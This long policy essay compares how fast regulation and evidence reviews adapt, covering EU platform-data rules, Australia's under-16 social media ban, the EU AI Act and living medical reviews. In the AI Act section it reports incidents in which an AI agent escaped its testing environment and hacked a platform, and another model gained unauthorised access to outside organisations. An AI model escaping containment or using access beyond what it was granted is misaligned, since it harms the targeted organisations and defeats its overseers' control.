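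The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to platform data, so that access no longer depends on the companies' goodwill. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks to society, such as harm to minors or elections. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it lacks the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it cannot simply refuse. The act applied in full from February 2024, but the detailed rules on internal data did not take effect until October 2025, nearly three years after the act entered into force. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which the act covers separately.

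Access to data should shorten the wait for descriptive findings and could help researchers find out when a platform changed its ranking, but it does not let them change anyone's feed. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, a set of recommendations from 31 researchers, cites an estimate that only 2% of studies in 20 years of online safety research were field experiments. Experiments without the company's consent need other methods, such as a browser extension that reorders posts on the user's own screen. In 2025 a team used this method to reorder X feeds without the platform's approval. When it reduced posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democracy, users' feelings about the other side changed. One expert told Science Media Centre Spain that this appeared to contradict the 2023 Meta result, though that experiment had reordered all posts rather than targeting hostile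 ones.

Munger has concluded that academic studies cannot govern platforms after the fact. Giglietto writes in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that Munger wants regulators to make companies measure and disclose their own effects. The companies already have the data and run the experiments, but a regulator would still need enough access to check the results.

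### Testing remedies before the evidence is complete

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias, who runs a Cornell laboratory that studies technology with the public, also blame the order in which the work is done. Their 2025 paper, *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, describes a cycle in which companies leave safety research to outside scientists who lack money and data. The scientists cannot produce strong causal evidence in time, so governments do not regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Matias said in the University of Cambridge's account of the paper that a study may be out of date by the time researchers finish it, even before it is published.

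Orben and Matias propose to change the cycle at several points. Public registries would collect reports of harm, as registries of vehicle crashes do, so that researchers could spot patterns before long studies were done. Tests of possible remedies would begin alongside the research into harm. A panel of experts or affected people would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy, a standard that Orben and Matias call minimum viable evidence. If a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests, the panel would lower the standard for that company to discourage secrecy.

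Parallel testing could save years, because a trial of a safer design also provides evidence about the harm. If children sleep better after a platform stops sending notifications at night, the notifications were probably part of the problem. Registries provide weaker evidence, since people report what they already suspect and news coverage can prompt a burst of reports. Trial results could still go out of date, for example if the company redesigned its night-time notifications, so testing would have to continue.

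### Australia's under-16 rule

In November 2024, 11 months after the National Academies committee found no proof of harm across the population, the Australian parliament passed a law requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The requirement took effect on 10 December 2025 and applies to platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube, Facebook and X. Platforms that don't comply risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

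The rule took effect a year after the vote, which gave researchers time to question teenagers beforehand. A team led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the rule began and three months after. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or submit a photo, and 15–19% reported using a fake account. Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

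The regulator, eSafety, reported a similar result on 31 July 2026 from a much larger survey of more than 4,000 people, part of a two-year study, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). eSafety blamed the companies' weak age checks. Most children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often in March as before the rule, and their parents knew less about it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). The survey also covered AI chatbots, which the 2023 American reports had not assessed. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reported no statistically significant change in chatbot use, so there was no sign that teenagers had switched to them.

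These findings reached the public within about four months of the surveys, compared with 31 months for the first Meta papers. The question was simpler, and no company had to take part. But the findings mostly show how well the platforms enforced the rule in its first three months. Because most of the children were still using social media, neither survey can show whether keeping children off it improves their health. The Newcastle team expects the full effects to take years to emerge.

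The Australian government defended its social media ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, iTnews reported in *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair in that governments do not repeal drinking-age laws because some teenagers drink, but doctors know far more about the effects of alcohol than anyone yet knows about the effects of social media feeds. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had already begun advancing similar legislation by June 2026, when the Newcastle team published one of the first evaluations of the Australian ban.

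## The EU AI Act and the arrival of general-purpose models

On 21 April 2021, the European Commission proposed a law to regulate AI across the European Union. It also published an impact assessment, the formal study in which EU officials compare the options for a major law. An impact assessment covers much of the same ground as a technology assessment, though its writers work for the institution that wants the law. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, while the European Parliament and the member states' governments were still working on the text. The Commission had proposed almost nothing that would apply to it, apart from a duty to tell people they were talking to a machine.

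### Sorting AI by its use

The Commission built the proposal on "intended purpose". This is the use that a system's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The proposal had four tiers of risk:

- banned practices, such as social scoring by public authorities
- high-risk systems, which providers could sell only after meeting requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy
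- systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, whose use people had to disclose
- everything else, with no new duties

The high-risk tier covered AI that keeps a regulated product safe, such as a lift or a medical device, and also stand-alone uses in eight areas, including education, hiring, policing and border control.

Regulating AI by its use was reasonable for the software of 2021. A face-matching program is harmless in a photo album but can do serious damage at a border, so the danger depends more on the use than on the technique. Officials also knew what harms to expect, because employers and banks had been rejecting people unfairly long before they had AI.

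The impact assessment compared five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding rules for high-risk AI, the same rules plus voluntary codes for other AI, and binding rules for all AI. The Commission chose the fourth, but only the fifth would have reliably covered a system with no particular use. The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI applications would count as high-risk, and that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average system priced at about €170,000. Checking compliance could cost another €3,000–7,500.

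The drafters expected the technology to change. They defined AI partly through a list of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods, and let the Commission extend the list without a new law. Parliament and the governments later dropped the list, though it had caused much less trouble than the assumption that every system has an identifiable purpose.

### Models without an intended purpose

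General-purpose models already existed when the AI Act was proposed. OpenAI had opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers ten months earlier, and researchers at Stanford named such systems "foundation models" four months after the proposal. A model of this kind can write a job advertisement, rank the applicants, tutor a child and summarise a police file, and its developer cannot list every use in advance.

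The 2021 text offered two unsatisfactory ways to handle general-purpose models. Under the first, a developer that named no high-risk purpose had no high-risk duties. If another firm then built a tool for ranking job applicants on top of the model, that firm would become the provider and would have to answer for the quality of training data it had never seen. Under the second, regulators could hold the developer responsible for every possible use, but the requirements were written for a known use, with particular people affected and a particular employee supervising. The cost estimates had the same problem, because they were calculated per system and a single model can underlie thousands of products.

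The categories had failed here, since a new edition of the impact assessment with better cost data would still have counted systems by use.

### How lawmakers repaired the proposal

Governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. Slovenia, which chaired the Council (where the governments negotiate), added general-purpose systems to a draft in November 2021. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but diplomats had already settled the text. It still regulated general-purpose systems according to their uses. It applied high-risk requirements to those that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to write the details within 18 months of the law taking effect. A developer could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

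The position Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 put duties on the developers of foundation models, however their customers used the models. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data, test and document the model, and register it. Those whose models generated text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models themselves. Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

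The final law, Regulation 2024/1689, keeps the risk tiers for AI systems and adds a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

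Lawmakers thus updated the law during its adoption, but nobody published a new impact assessment for the chapter they had added. The original assessment was almost 39 months old when the law was published. The interim International AI Safety Report, which might have filled some of the gap, came out on 17 May 2024, after Parliament's vote.

### Four ways to update the law

Much of the detail in the AI Act is in annexes and thresholds that the Commission can change by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself under a power the law gives it. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, they have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission's powers last five years and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

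The code of practice and the scientific panel are also meant to keep the rules current, without a change to the law.

| Part of the Act | Who can trigger a change | How long it takes | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses | The Commission | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | None |
| Training-compute threshold | The Commission | The same | None |
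| Code of practice | The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, with outside experts and companies | About ten months for the first version | First version in use, no revision |
| Alerts about dangerous models | The scientific panel | No fixed time | No alert announced |

The Commission has the least freedom with the list of high-risk uses. Under *Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it can add a use only if the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and the use falls in an area already on the list. Adding a new area requires a new law. Article 7 does not apply until December 2027, because lawmakers postponed it along with the high-risk duties. The five-year term of the Commission's power began in August 2024, so two-thirds of it will have passed before the Commission can use the power.

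The Commission must check every year whether this list and the list of banned practices need changing. One such report, the European Commission's *Rapport fra Kommissionen til Europa-Parlamentet og Rådet* (Danish version), is dated 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. *Article 112* (European Commission) also requires a broader report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on matters such as whether to add areas to the list. A full evaluation of the law, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency, is due a year later and then every four years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. With a four-year interval, the evidence in the current edition is two years old on average, even if there is no publication lag.

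### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers can estimate this number before the model exists, but they can test its capabilities only afterward. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

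The threshold of $10^{25}$ operations was high in 2023, when outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $2 \times 10^{25}$. But the cost of reaching it keeps falling. A chip that sustains $10^{15}$ operations a second would take $10^{10}$ seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the threshold. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would take less than 12 days, and a cluster of 100,000 would take about 28 hours.

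If the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, it will cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. That is inconvenient for their developers but fairly safe for everyone else. The greater danger comes from models below the threshold. Outside estimates put the computing used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, at around a third of the threshold, although it competed with leading American models of the time. The threshold also counts only the computing used in training, so it leaves out the computing a model uses to work through a problem for a user, which developers have come to rely on for much of their models' ability.

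The Act gives the Commission two ways to respond. According to the European Commission, it can change the threshold or add others so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold based on its capabilities, number of users or access to tools. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, according to the article as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, but it does not appear to have designated any model this way. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, still sets the threshold at $10^{25}$, although it requires the Commission to change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

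### The code of practice and the scientific panel

The code of practice turns the Act's briefly worded duties on general-purpose models into detailed commitments. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024, with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners. They published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect. Signing is voluntary, so a revision would need the signatories' consent as well as new drafting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

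The AI Office planned to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should come by summer 2027. Officials are still explaining the first version. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets a single commitment, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The July amendment removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code through an implementing act, a type of binding rule, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect anyway. The Commission now only publishes its view on whether a code is adequate.

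The scientific panel is the part of the Act closest to a standing expert panel. It can alert the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or should carry the systemic-risk label, and the Commission can then investigate or designate the model. But the Commission appointed the members only in June 2026, ten months after the duties the panel helps enforce took effect. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no alerts. It describes a special meeting on 9 October and a regular one on 23 November, at which members were still settling the scope of their first projects.

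The panel has been useful in a less formal way. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. After the October meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from the two companies. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel uses alerts to draw attention to dangers, and these incidents were already widely known.

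### Late standards and postponed duties

The high-risk duties, the core of the 2021 proposal, were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The duties are written in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so providers need technical standards to know what to measure and how. In May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the final text, the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline, and many member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the duties.

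The Commission responded on 19 November 2025 with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, the duties on high-risk systems would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty and set fixed dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on stand-alone systems were originally due to begin.

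National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the omnibus the first substantive amendment to the Act. The omnibus mainly changes deadlines and keeps the risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Work on the standards is continuing, and lawmakers wanted companies to have them before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

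The delay also enlarges a loophole. The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, and the amendment makes clear that one unit sold before the start date is enough to exempt all later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can go on selling it unchanged without meeting the requirements. (Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

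Tools that turn photographs of real people into realistic nude images had spread since 2024, so in the same amendment Parliament and the Council banned AI systems that make such images without consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission could not have added it alone because it can update the annexes but not the list of banned practices, as Smuha (2025) points out in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

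The amendment took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. A delegated act is supposedly the quick route, but it may not be much quicker, because the Commission first consults experts and drafts the act, and the period for objections can then last six months. But eight months is probably close to the best case for ordinary legislation. The August deadline gave everyone a reason to hurry, and the original Act had taken more than three years.

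### Did the law adapt in time?

In the Act's defence, nobody had to comply with the outdated version, because lawmakers added general-purpose models before adoption. The duties for these models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The AI Office gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and had sent its first requests for information by 9 October. That day Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called the rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

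Luck played a large part in this. The impact assessment went out of date, but negotiations were slow enough that the text was still open when ChatGPT arrived, which kept the damage small. If Parliament and the Council had finished in 18 months, which would have been quick for a law of this size, the Act would have been complete a month before ChatGPT came out, probably with a weak provision on general-purpose systems or none.

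Critics can reply that lawmakers merely replaced the technology of 2021 with that of 2023. The compute threshold reflects the models of 2023. The headings of the high-risk list have barely changed since 2021 and will have no effect until December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, by which time most of those models will be obsolete. Even the 2026 amendment classifies AI agents awkwardly. It adds a list of technology codes that defines what the bodies certifying high-risk systems are competent to check. The list puts "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies that no other code covers, although most agents now run on general-purpose models, which have their own code.

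The summer's incidents exposed a deeper assumption in the Act, that danger begins when a company puts a model on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asks whether the law covers models that escape a testing environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the law. The answer may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot solve the problem by moving a threshold or adding an entry to an annex, because the exemption is in the body of the law.

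Enforcement also depends on what companies disclose. The companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and then sent its formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament warn that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations and call for the EU to be able to check figures such as computing use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism in Europe that the Commission has been slow to enforce the Act and has put few resources into the work.

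On balance, lawmakers adapted the Act well while it was a draft, and the 2026 amendment shows that they can reopen it within a year when they have a strong reason. The critics make a stronger case about the tools meant to make reopening unnecessary. More than two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission has not changed the threshold or the high-risk list, and the code is still in its first version. This is partly a matter of timing, since the panel is six months old and the power to change the high-risk list has not yet started. But the Commission has been able to change the threshold since August 2025, and the most capable models have been surpassed several times since then.

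## Living reviews in medicine

The European Commission can revise parts of the AI Act without a new law but has not yet changed any of them. Medical researchers have tried a more ambitious remedy, the living review, a review of the evidence that its authors keep revising as new studies appear. They have also counted how often authors do this.

### How fast a review ages

A systematic review answers a narrow question, such as whether a drug prevents deaths from a disease, using every relevant study. The authors decide in advance which kinds of study will count. They search several databases, and two people independently read the titles and abstracts of everything the search returns, then the full text of whatever looks relevant. They extract the results and judge how much each study's flaws could have distorted them. If the studies are similar enough, they combine the results in a meta-analysis,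 a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. These rules make it hard for authors to include only the studies that suit them, but following them often takes more than a year.

A systematic review covers evidence only up to the date of its last search. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews and found a median of eight months between the last search and publication. The gap was more than 18 months for about one in ten. Only 47% gave the search date in the abstract, so many readers would have relied on the publication date, which makes the evidence look newer than it is.

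Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, took 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005 and checked whether later trials would have changed their findings. They counted a review as needing an update if a main result gained or lost statistical significance, if the size of an effect changed by at least half, or if the new evidence would alter a doctor's decision in some other way, for example by revealing a harm. The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 23% needed updating within two years, and 7% were already out of date when published.

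The half-life of 5.5 years is close to the five years of the slow field in the worked example. The simple decay curve also fits quite well, since at that half-life it implies that 22% of reviews go out of date within two years. Reviews of heart and circulatory disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the rest. The team judged the reviews without specialists in each subject, so individual verdicts may be wrong.

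Few authors update their reviews nearly this often. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, used to recommend an update every two years. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* counted 8,141 Cochrane reviews of treatments and other interventions and found that authors had never updated 63% of them. When authors did update a review, the median wait was 57 months.

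Updating every review more often would waste a lot of work, though. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* looked at 204 updated Cochrane reviews that had a meta-analysis of their main outcome. In 111 of them, a new search had found no trials to add to that analysis. The conclusion changed in only eight. These figures are compatible with those of Shojania and colleagues, who used a lower bar for change and a sample of reviews directly relevant to clinical practice. A fixed schedule updates the few reviews that are about to change too late, and most others too often.

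### How a living review works

Researchers proposed the living review in 2014 as a way to keep medical reviews from going out of date. Reviewers search for new studies often but rewrite the text only when a new study matters. The approach suits questions that decision-makers care about, where the evidence is weak and researchers are producing more.

The best description of the method comes from a Cochrane review of whether e-cigarettes help people to stop smoking. It began as an ordinary review in 2014 and became a living one in 2020. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, explain how their team does it:

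1. **Rules.** Before starting, the team publishes how often it will search, what will trigger a new version and when it will consider stopping.
2. **Search.** At the start of each month, an automated search of the main medical databases returns only the records added since the last one.
3. **Screening.** Within a week, two people independently check the new records against the review's criteria.
4. **Extraction.** Two authors record the results of any new study and assess its quality, whether or not a new version is due.
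5. **Decision.** The team starts a full update only if the new evidence changes a conclusion or how certain it is, or covers something new, such as the first trial in pregnant women.
6. **New version.** The team aims to publish within three months of the search that triggered the update.
7. **Retirement.** The team considers stopping when the evidence is certain enough or decision-makers no longer need the answer.

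Deciding whether to update the review is the hardest step, because the team cannot be sure that a new study changes the result without redoing the analysis. In practice, if the study points the other way or the existing estimate is imprecise, the team tests the study's effect by adding it to the meta-analysis. Monthly searches continue while the team prepares a new version. If a search finds a study that would change a key conclusion again, such as a new sign of serious harm, the team stops the update to include it.

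Retiring a living review is rarer. A review of delayed antibiotic prescriptions, which a patient fills only if the illness doesn't improve, began monthly searches in May 2017. It stopped them in August 2022 because the evidence was judged to have become reasonably certain.

Under this method, the text can be a year old while the search behind it is only a month old. Publishing the results of each search lets readers know that no evidence found since the last version has overturned its conclusions. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the authors have found nothing new or have stopped looking. The e-cigarette team posts its findings every month in a spreadsheet and briefing documents.

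Living reviews can also adapt their questions to some extent. After consulting policy partners and members of the public, the e-cigarette team added longer-term use of e-cigarettes or other quitting aids as an outcome, and announced the change before making it. But a team that widens its scope has to change its search and probably reconsider studies it has already rejected. Frequent searching also can't speed up the research itself. Before 2020, the few relevant trials had tested outdated e-cigarettes, the same problem that Gabashvili measured in studies of AI models.

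### What happened to the Covid-19 reviews

The Covid-19 pandemic was the largest test of living reviews. By 2021, researchers were publishing about 14,500 papers a month on the disease, and doctors needed to know which treatments worked. Cochrane published 25 Covid-19 living reviews. *Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) reports on their status in June 2023.

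Thirteen of the 25 reviews had no updates, eight had one, and four had more than one. Six teams had planned to update their reviews every four to six months, and one kept to that schedule.

De Silva and colleagues then took the 16 reviews of treatment or prevention whose authors still described them as living, and compared them with a full list of Covid-19 trials. They found 241 trials that fitted the reviews' criteria. The reviews had dealt with 118 of these and listed four more as awaiting assessment. The other 119, with more than 36,000 participants in total, were missing.

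The searches were thorough, since only one of the missing trials had been available before the authors last searched. Another 49 came out after the authors submitted their latest version but before Cochrane published it, and 69 came out after publication.

A review that is missing a trial can still have the right conclusion. The six authors who gave interviews mostly thought their conclusions still held, and some said doctors had stopped using the treatment anyway. They could easily be right, since ordinary updates seldom change a conclusion. But only one of the 20 reviews that Cochrane's library still presented as living, on the antiviral Paxlovid, let readers check by giving them access to the studies its authors had found since publication. One author said of her team's decision to stop updating that "nobody knows what we are thinking". De Silva and colleagues call reviews that are living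 in name only "zombie" reviews.

Living reviews from other publishers have a similar record. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) identified 97 living reviews on Covid-19, 34 of which had been updated. It also found considerable duplication, including four reviews of rapid antigen tests and four of how well vaccines worked. No review had a clear statement that it had ended.

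Akl and colleagues (2023), in *The life and death of living systematic reviews*, surveyed 76 living reviews on all subjects up to April 2021, 63% of them related to Covid-19, and found a median of two versions each. That figure is generous because it counts protocols, which describe the planned methods before there are any results, so a team that published a protocol and one edition is credited with two versions. Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews*, sorted the 279 publications from the same reviews by type and found that 31 were protocols.

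The survey by Akl and colleagues suggests that teams tend to keep to their update schedule for a while and then stop. Among the 19 reviews with a planned interval and at least one update, the typical team took only 12% longer than planned between versions. But eight of the 19 had gone more than three times their planned interval without a new version, and no review in the survey carried a retirement notice.

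### Why the authors stopped

One cause of delay was the number of new papers. Heron's team ran a living review of people who catch SARS-CoV-2 without showing symptoms. Their search returned 89 records in March 2020, 688 in June and 4,213 in February 2021. The core team of seven could not keep up, so they narrowed the review's scope and recruited 20 volunteers, who each gave at least three hours a month. They posted their first results online in spring 2020, 35 days after searching. They last searched in July 2021, and the peer-reviewed article came out 324 days later, in May 2022.

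Cochrane's own editing also slowed down. It published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months. None of the 13 submitted later were published that quickly, and ten took more than six months. De Silva and colleagues link this to a reorganisation of Cochrane's editorial system. One author said that by the time an update appeared it was out of date, and her team was already working on the next one.

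Grants also ended as the emergency passed, and doctors who had written reviews in 2020 went back to their normal work. Some teams concluded that the research was not worth following. One retired its review of diagnostic tests because low-quality studies kept appearing and added nothing to what the team could tell readers.

### How old the evidence was

Cochrane's figures make it possible to estimate the age of the evidence with the formula $L + T/2$, where $L$ is the publication lag and $T$ the update interval. The median time from search to publication was 152 days, and the median time between versions was 410 days. The average age is then

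$$152 + \frac{410}{2} = 357 \text{ days}$$

That is about a year. On the last day before a new version, the evidence was 562 days old (152 + 410), or about 18 months.

The 152-day median covers all 44 published versions, including first editions, while the 410-day median covers only the 12 reviews that were updated. The 410-day figure therefore describes the more successful half of the reviews and leaves out the other 13, whose evidence continued to age.

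Even so, evidence that is a year old on average is much more current than usual. The median lag for reviews in general is eight months, and the median time between versions of updated Cochrane reviews is 57 months. A review with both would have evidence that is three years old on average, so authors who kept a living review going cut the average age by roughly two-thirds. That would be excellent in most of medicine, but Covid-19 changed too fast for it to be enough. The Omicron variant, which spread around the world in the winter of 2021–22, made antibody treatments that earlier trials had supported less effective.

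### Two teams that kept up

The e-cigarette team had completed 30 monthly searches and three full updates by the time it described its methods. It had a grant from Cancer Research UK, a core group of three who met weekly, and an agreed procedure with its editors, whom it emailed as soon as it decided to update. Its subject was also manageable, because the team was looking for a fairly small number of trials rather than following thousands of papers a month.

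In March 2020 a group of Australian health organisations formed a national taskforce to write Covid-19 treatment guidelines for doctors and revise them every week. Hewitt, McDonald and colleagues (2023) report in *Weekly updating of guideline recommendations was feasible* that the taskforce published 37 major versions in its first year and used 129 studies of drug treatments. The median time from a study's publication to its inclusion was 27 days, though the longest was 234.

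If studies appear at a steady rate, a study waits on average half an update interval for the next search and then the whole publication lag, so the average wait is also $L + T/2$. For the Cochrane reviews that is about 357 days, 13 times the Australian median. The comparison is rough, because it compares an average with a median and Hewitt's figure leaves out any study that the taskforce never used.

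McDonald and Turner (2024) describe the taskforce's daily routine in *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*. Each morning one information specialist, McDonald, checked the main journals, databases and preprint servers and sent a summary to the evidence team, which met at 9.30 to divide up the work. Panels of doctors then discussed the evidence and agreed on changes, which the taskforce published on MAGICapp, an online platform for guidelines, without waiting for journal publication. On 16 July 2020 a new version drew attention to a major British trial of the drug hydroxychloroquine, a day after the trial's results came out.

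The search took only about 15 hours a week in 2020 and 2021. The taskforce covered just the care of people who already had Covid-19, so McDonald could mostly look for randomised trials, which databases label consistently. For questions that needed other kinds of study, the taskforce relied on living reviews by other groups.

About half of the studies used in the first year appeared initially as preprints, which avoided most of the delay of journal publication. But the taskforce later had to remove several studies of the drugs hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin after other researchers found problems with the studies' methods.

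The other steps needed many more people. *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19* (Turner, Elliott and colleagues, 2022) reports the equivalent of 11 full-time staff after five months, many of them on loan from other jobs, and more than 200 other contributors. One participant said people were still "working 'til midnight". *100 updates to living COVID guidelines* (McGloughlin, Homer and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians had also given more than 25,000 unpaid hours by August 2022, roughly equal to another six full-time staff over nearly two and a half years.

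Most of this evidence comes from people who ran the taskforce. Turner was its director, and she and McDonald helped write Cochrane's guidance on living reviews. But they also wrote, with a third author, the study that found 119 missing trials, so they have not hidden the method's failures.

The Australian government stopped paying for the guidelines at the end of 2022. According to newsGP's *‘Disappointing news’: Government pulls Clinical Taskforce funking*, the health department said that the taskforce had always been temporary, and cited an official review's conclusion that there was no need for several bodies to give clinical advice. Congress had made a similar argument about duplication when it closed OTA. The co-chair of one of the taskforce's panels replied that he knew of no other group that could replicate the work, and credited the guidelines with a rise in the use of Paxlovid, the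 preferred antiviral. The taskforce cut its evidence team by two-thirds and published its 74th version in May 2023. It retired the guidelines that August and announced that it had done so, which most living review teams do not do.

### Handing the work to AI

Several of the Cochrane authors hoped software would take over the repetitive work, and researchers have since tested large language models on it. They usually report recall, the share of relevant studies the model finds. Reviewers want it close to 100%, because they may never discover that a study is missing.

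Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a living review of drugs for people with depression who have lost the ability to feel pleasure. They spent three months refining the instructions on about 1,000 records that people had already screened, then ran the model on nearly 12,000 others and on two later updates. It kept every study the human reviewers ultimately included, and would have cut the number of records to screen by 66% in the original search and by 79% and 86% in the updates. The updates added only three studies in total, so keeping all of them is weak evidence that the model won't miss studies. They also had only 167 and 334 records, which a person could probably screen in a day or two. The savings matter far more for a review like Heron's, which has thousands of records to screen at a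 time.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* went further and tested an AI system, otto-SR, on several stages of the work:

| Task | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies found in screening | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies correctly rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted accurately | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The team then used otto-SR to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews, screening 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, against 64 in the originals, though some of the extra studies may simply have been published since. Once two people had checked every discrepancy, the main result was newly statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one. According to a 2026 conference abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, all 12 reviews took two days.

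Other teams have had mixed results, partly because they used weaker models. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on five reviews. Two found at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review, but the third, Qwen 2.5, found as few as 77%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two versions of Meta's Llama found only 67.5% and 80%, too few for the researchers to let them reject records unsupervised. *Batch Size Effects on Mid-2025 State-of-the-Art Large Language Model Performance* notes that most published tests of AI screening used models that are now outdated. Current models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate what AI can do for a review today.

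Screening is only part of the work of a review. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* assumes that a review takes about 67 weeks and that screening takes up a fifth of that. With looser instructions, the models found 98.8% of relevant studies but let through so many irrelevant ones that they saved only about a week. Stricter instructions saved more time but missed over a quarter of the relevant studies. Systems such as otto-SR, which reject irrelevant records accurately and also extract the data, could save much more.

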